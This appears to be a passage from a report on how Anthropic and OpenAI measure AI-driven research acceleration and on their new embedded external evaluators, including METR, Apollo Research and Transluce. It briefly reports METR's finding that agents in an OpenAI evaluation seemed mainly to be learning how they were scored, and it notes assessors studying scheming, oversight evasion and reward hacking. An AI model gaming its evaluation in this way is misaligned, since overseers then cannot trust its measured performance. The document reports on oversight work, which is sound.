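Both companies warn that research as a whole won't speed up as much as these activities. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast. The project then takes 60% + 40%/8 = 65% of its former time, which makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

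The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which staff estimated how much they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI, a situation nobody observed. Anthropic expects the true effect to be somewhat smaller. It cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, which found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Each company also uses an AI judge to decide whether agents succeed, but the two define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. OpenAI counts some tasks that needed human help as successes. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. OpenAI also leaves tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate. If agents succeed at 60 tasks,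 fail at 20 and have uncertain outcomes on 20, the reported rate is 75%.

Anthropic's next-step test started from moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Models saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and a later model, Mythos Preview, won 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. The test can therefore track improvement between models, but it can't show that a model has better judgment than researchers.

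TASTE, another Anthropic test of research judgment, uses people's verdicts instead of an AI judge's. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6 and records which proposal in each pair experienced safety researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with 77% of these preferences, so a model that disagrees with some of them isn't necessarily wrong.

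The speedup test is less open to interpretation because the goal and the checks for correct output are fixed in advance. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is. The increase in speedup from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 is more informative than either figure alone, since both models started from the same kind of task.

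In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model. According to its data, the computing it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so looking at Astra-class models alone would have greatly overstated the slowdown.

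### Measuring from outside

Outside tests with ready-made tasks, such as InnovationEval, can't show whether a model can tell which questions are worth asking, or how much faster a whole laboratory works. Outsiders can look for acceleration in public records instead. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined whether various kinds of discovery had become more frequent, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. By August, discovery had accelerated sharply for security vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but had not changed dramatically for optimizations. This approach needs no company's permission but misses anything a company keeps to itself.

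### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside check on a company's acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

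METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The choice of analysis affected the ratio about as much as the noise did. Other analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR settled on about 2 for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

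METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. He also notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR did its own analysis, but Anthropic built the index and supplied the data, so any flaw in the index would carry over to METR's estimate.

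Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst with the same access might have reached a different figure.

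Even so, the access revealed an estimate that the public couldn't have seen. Anthropic's public report in August had described the speedup from AI as substantial but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

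In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The terms of access

Companies used to let outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which can't be tested through the model alone. Inside information can also reveal why agents behave as they do. In its August 2026 investigation of an OpenAI evaluation, for example, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how they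 were scored.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. Its members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and can assess its models, safety practices and handling of incidents. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

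OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
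| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI keeps more control over these projects than Anthropic's October terms would allow. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research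 can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Publication may also take longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report appears. This delay can protect users if the report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives similar reasons for Anthropic's own limits: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

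METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of acceleration, although Anthropic provided free tokens. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

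### Objections and results so far

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees the program doesn't fulfill the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

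Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the Anthropic arrangement on other grounds. He argues that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. He wrote this in September, before METR published its estimate. METR's criticism of Anthropic's public wording is some evidence that it can disagree with the company, but it doesn't resolve the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

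Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides for escalation, but it is for a six-week pilot rather than continuous assessment.

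These arrangements are new and have little record of results. METR's two November reports are the main evidence from inside Anthropic, but they don't really test the October terms, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them, not only a few narrow categories. Redactions have sometimes mattered less. METR stated that, except where noted, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI left out no redacted information important to its conclusions.

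Transluce's six-week project at OpenAI began only in December, and Apollo's four-month project there will run into 2027. The announced projects concern alignment, monitoring and model internals, not research acceleration, so no outside check is planned for OpenAI's figures on its own progress, including the 3.1 agent workdays.
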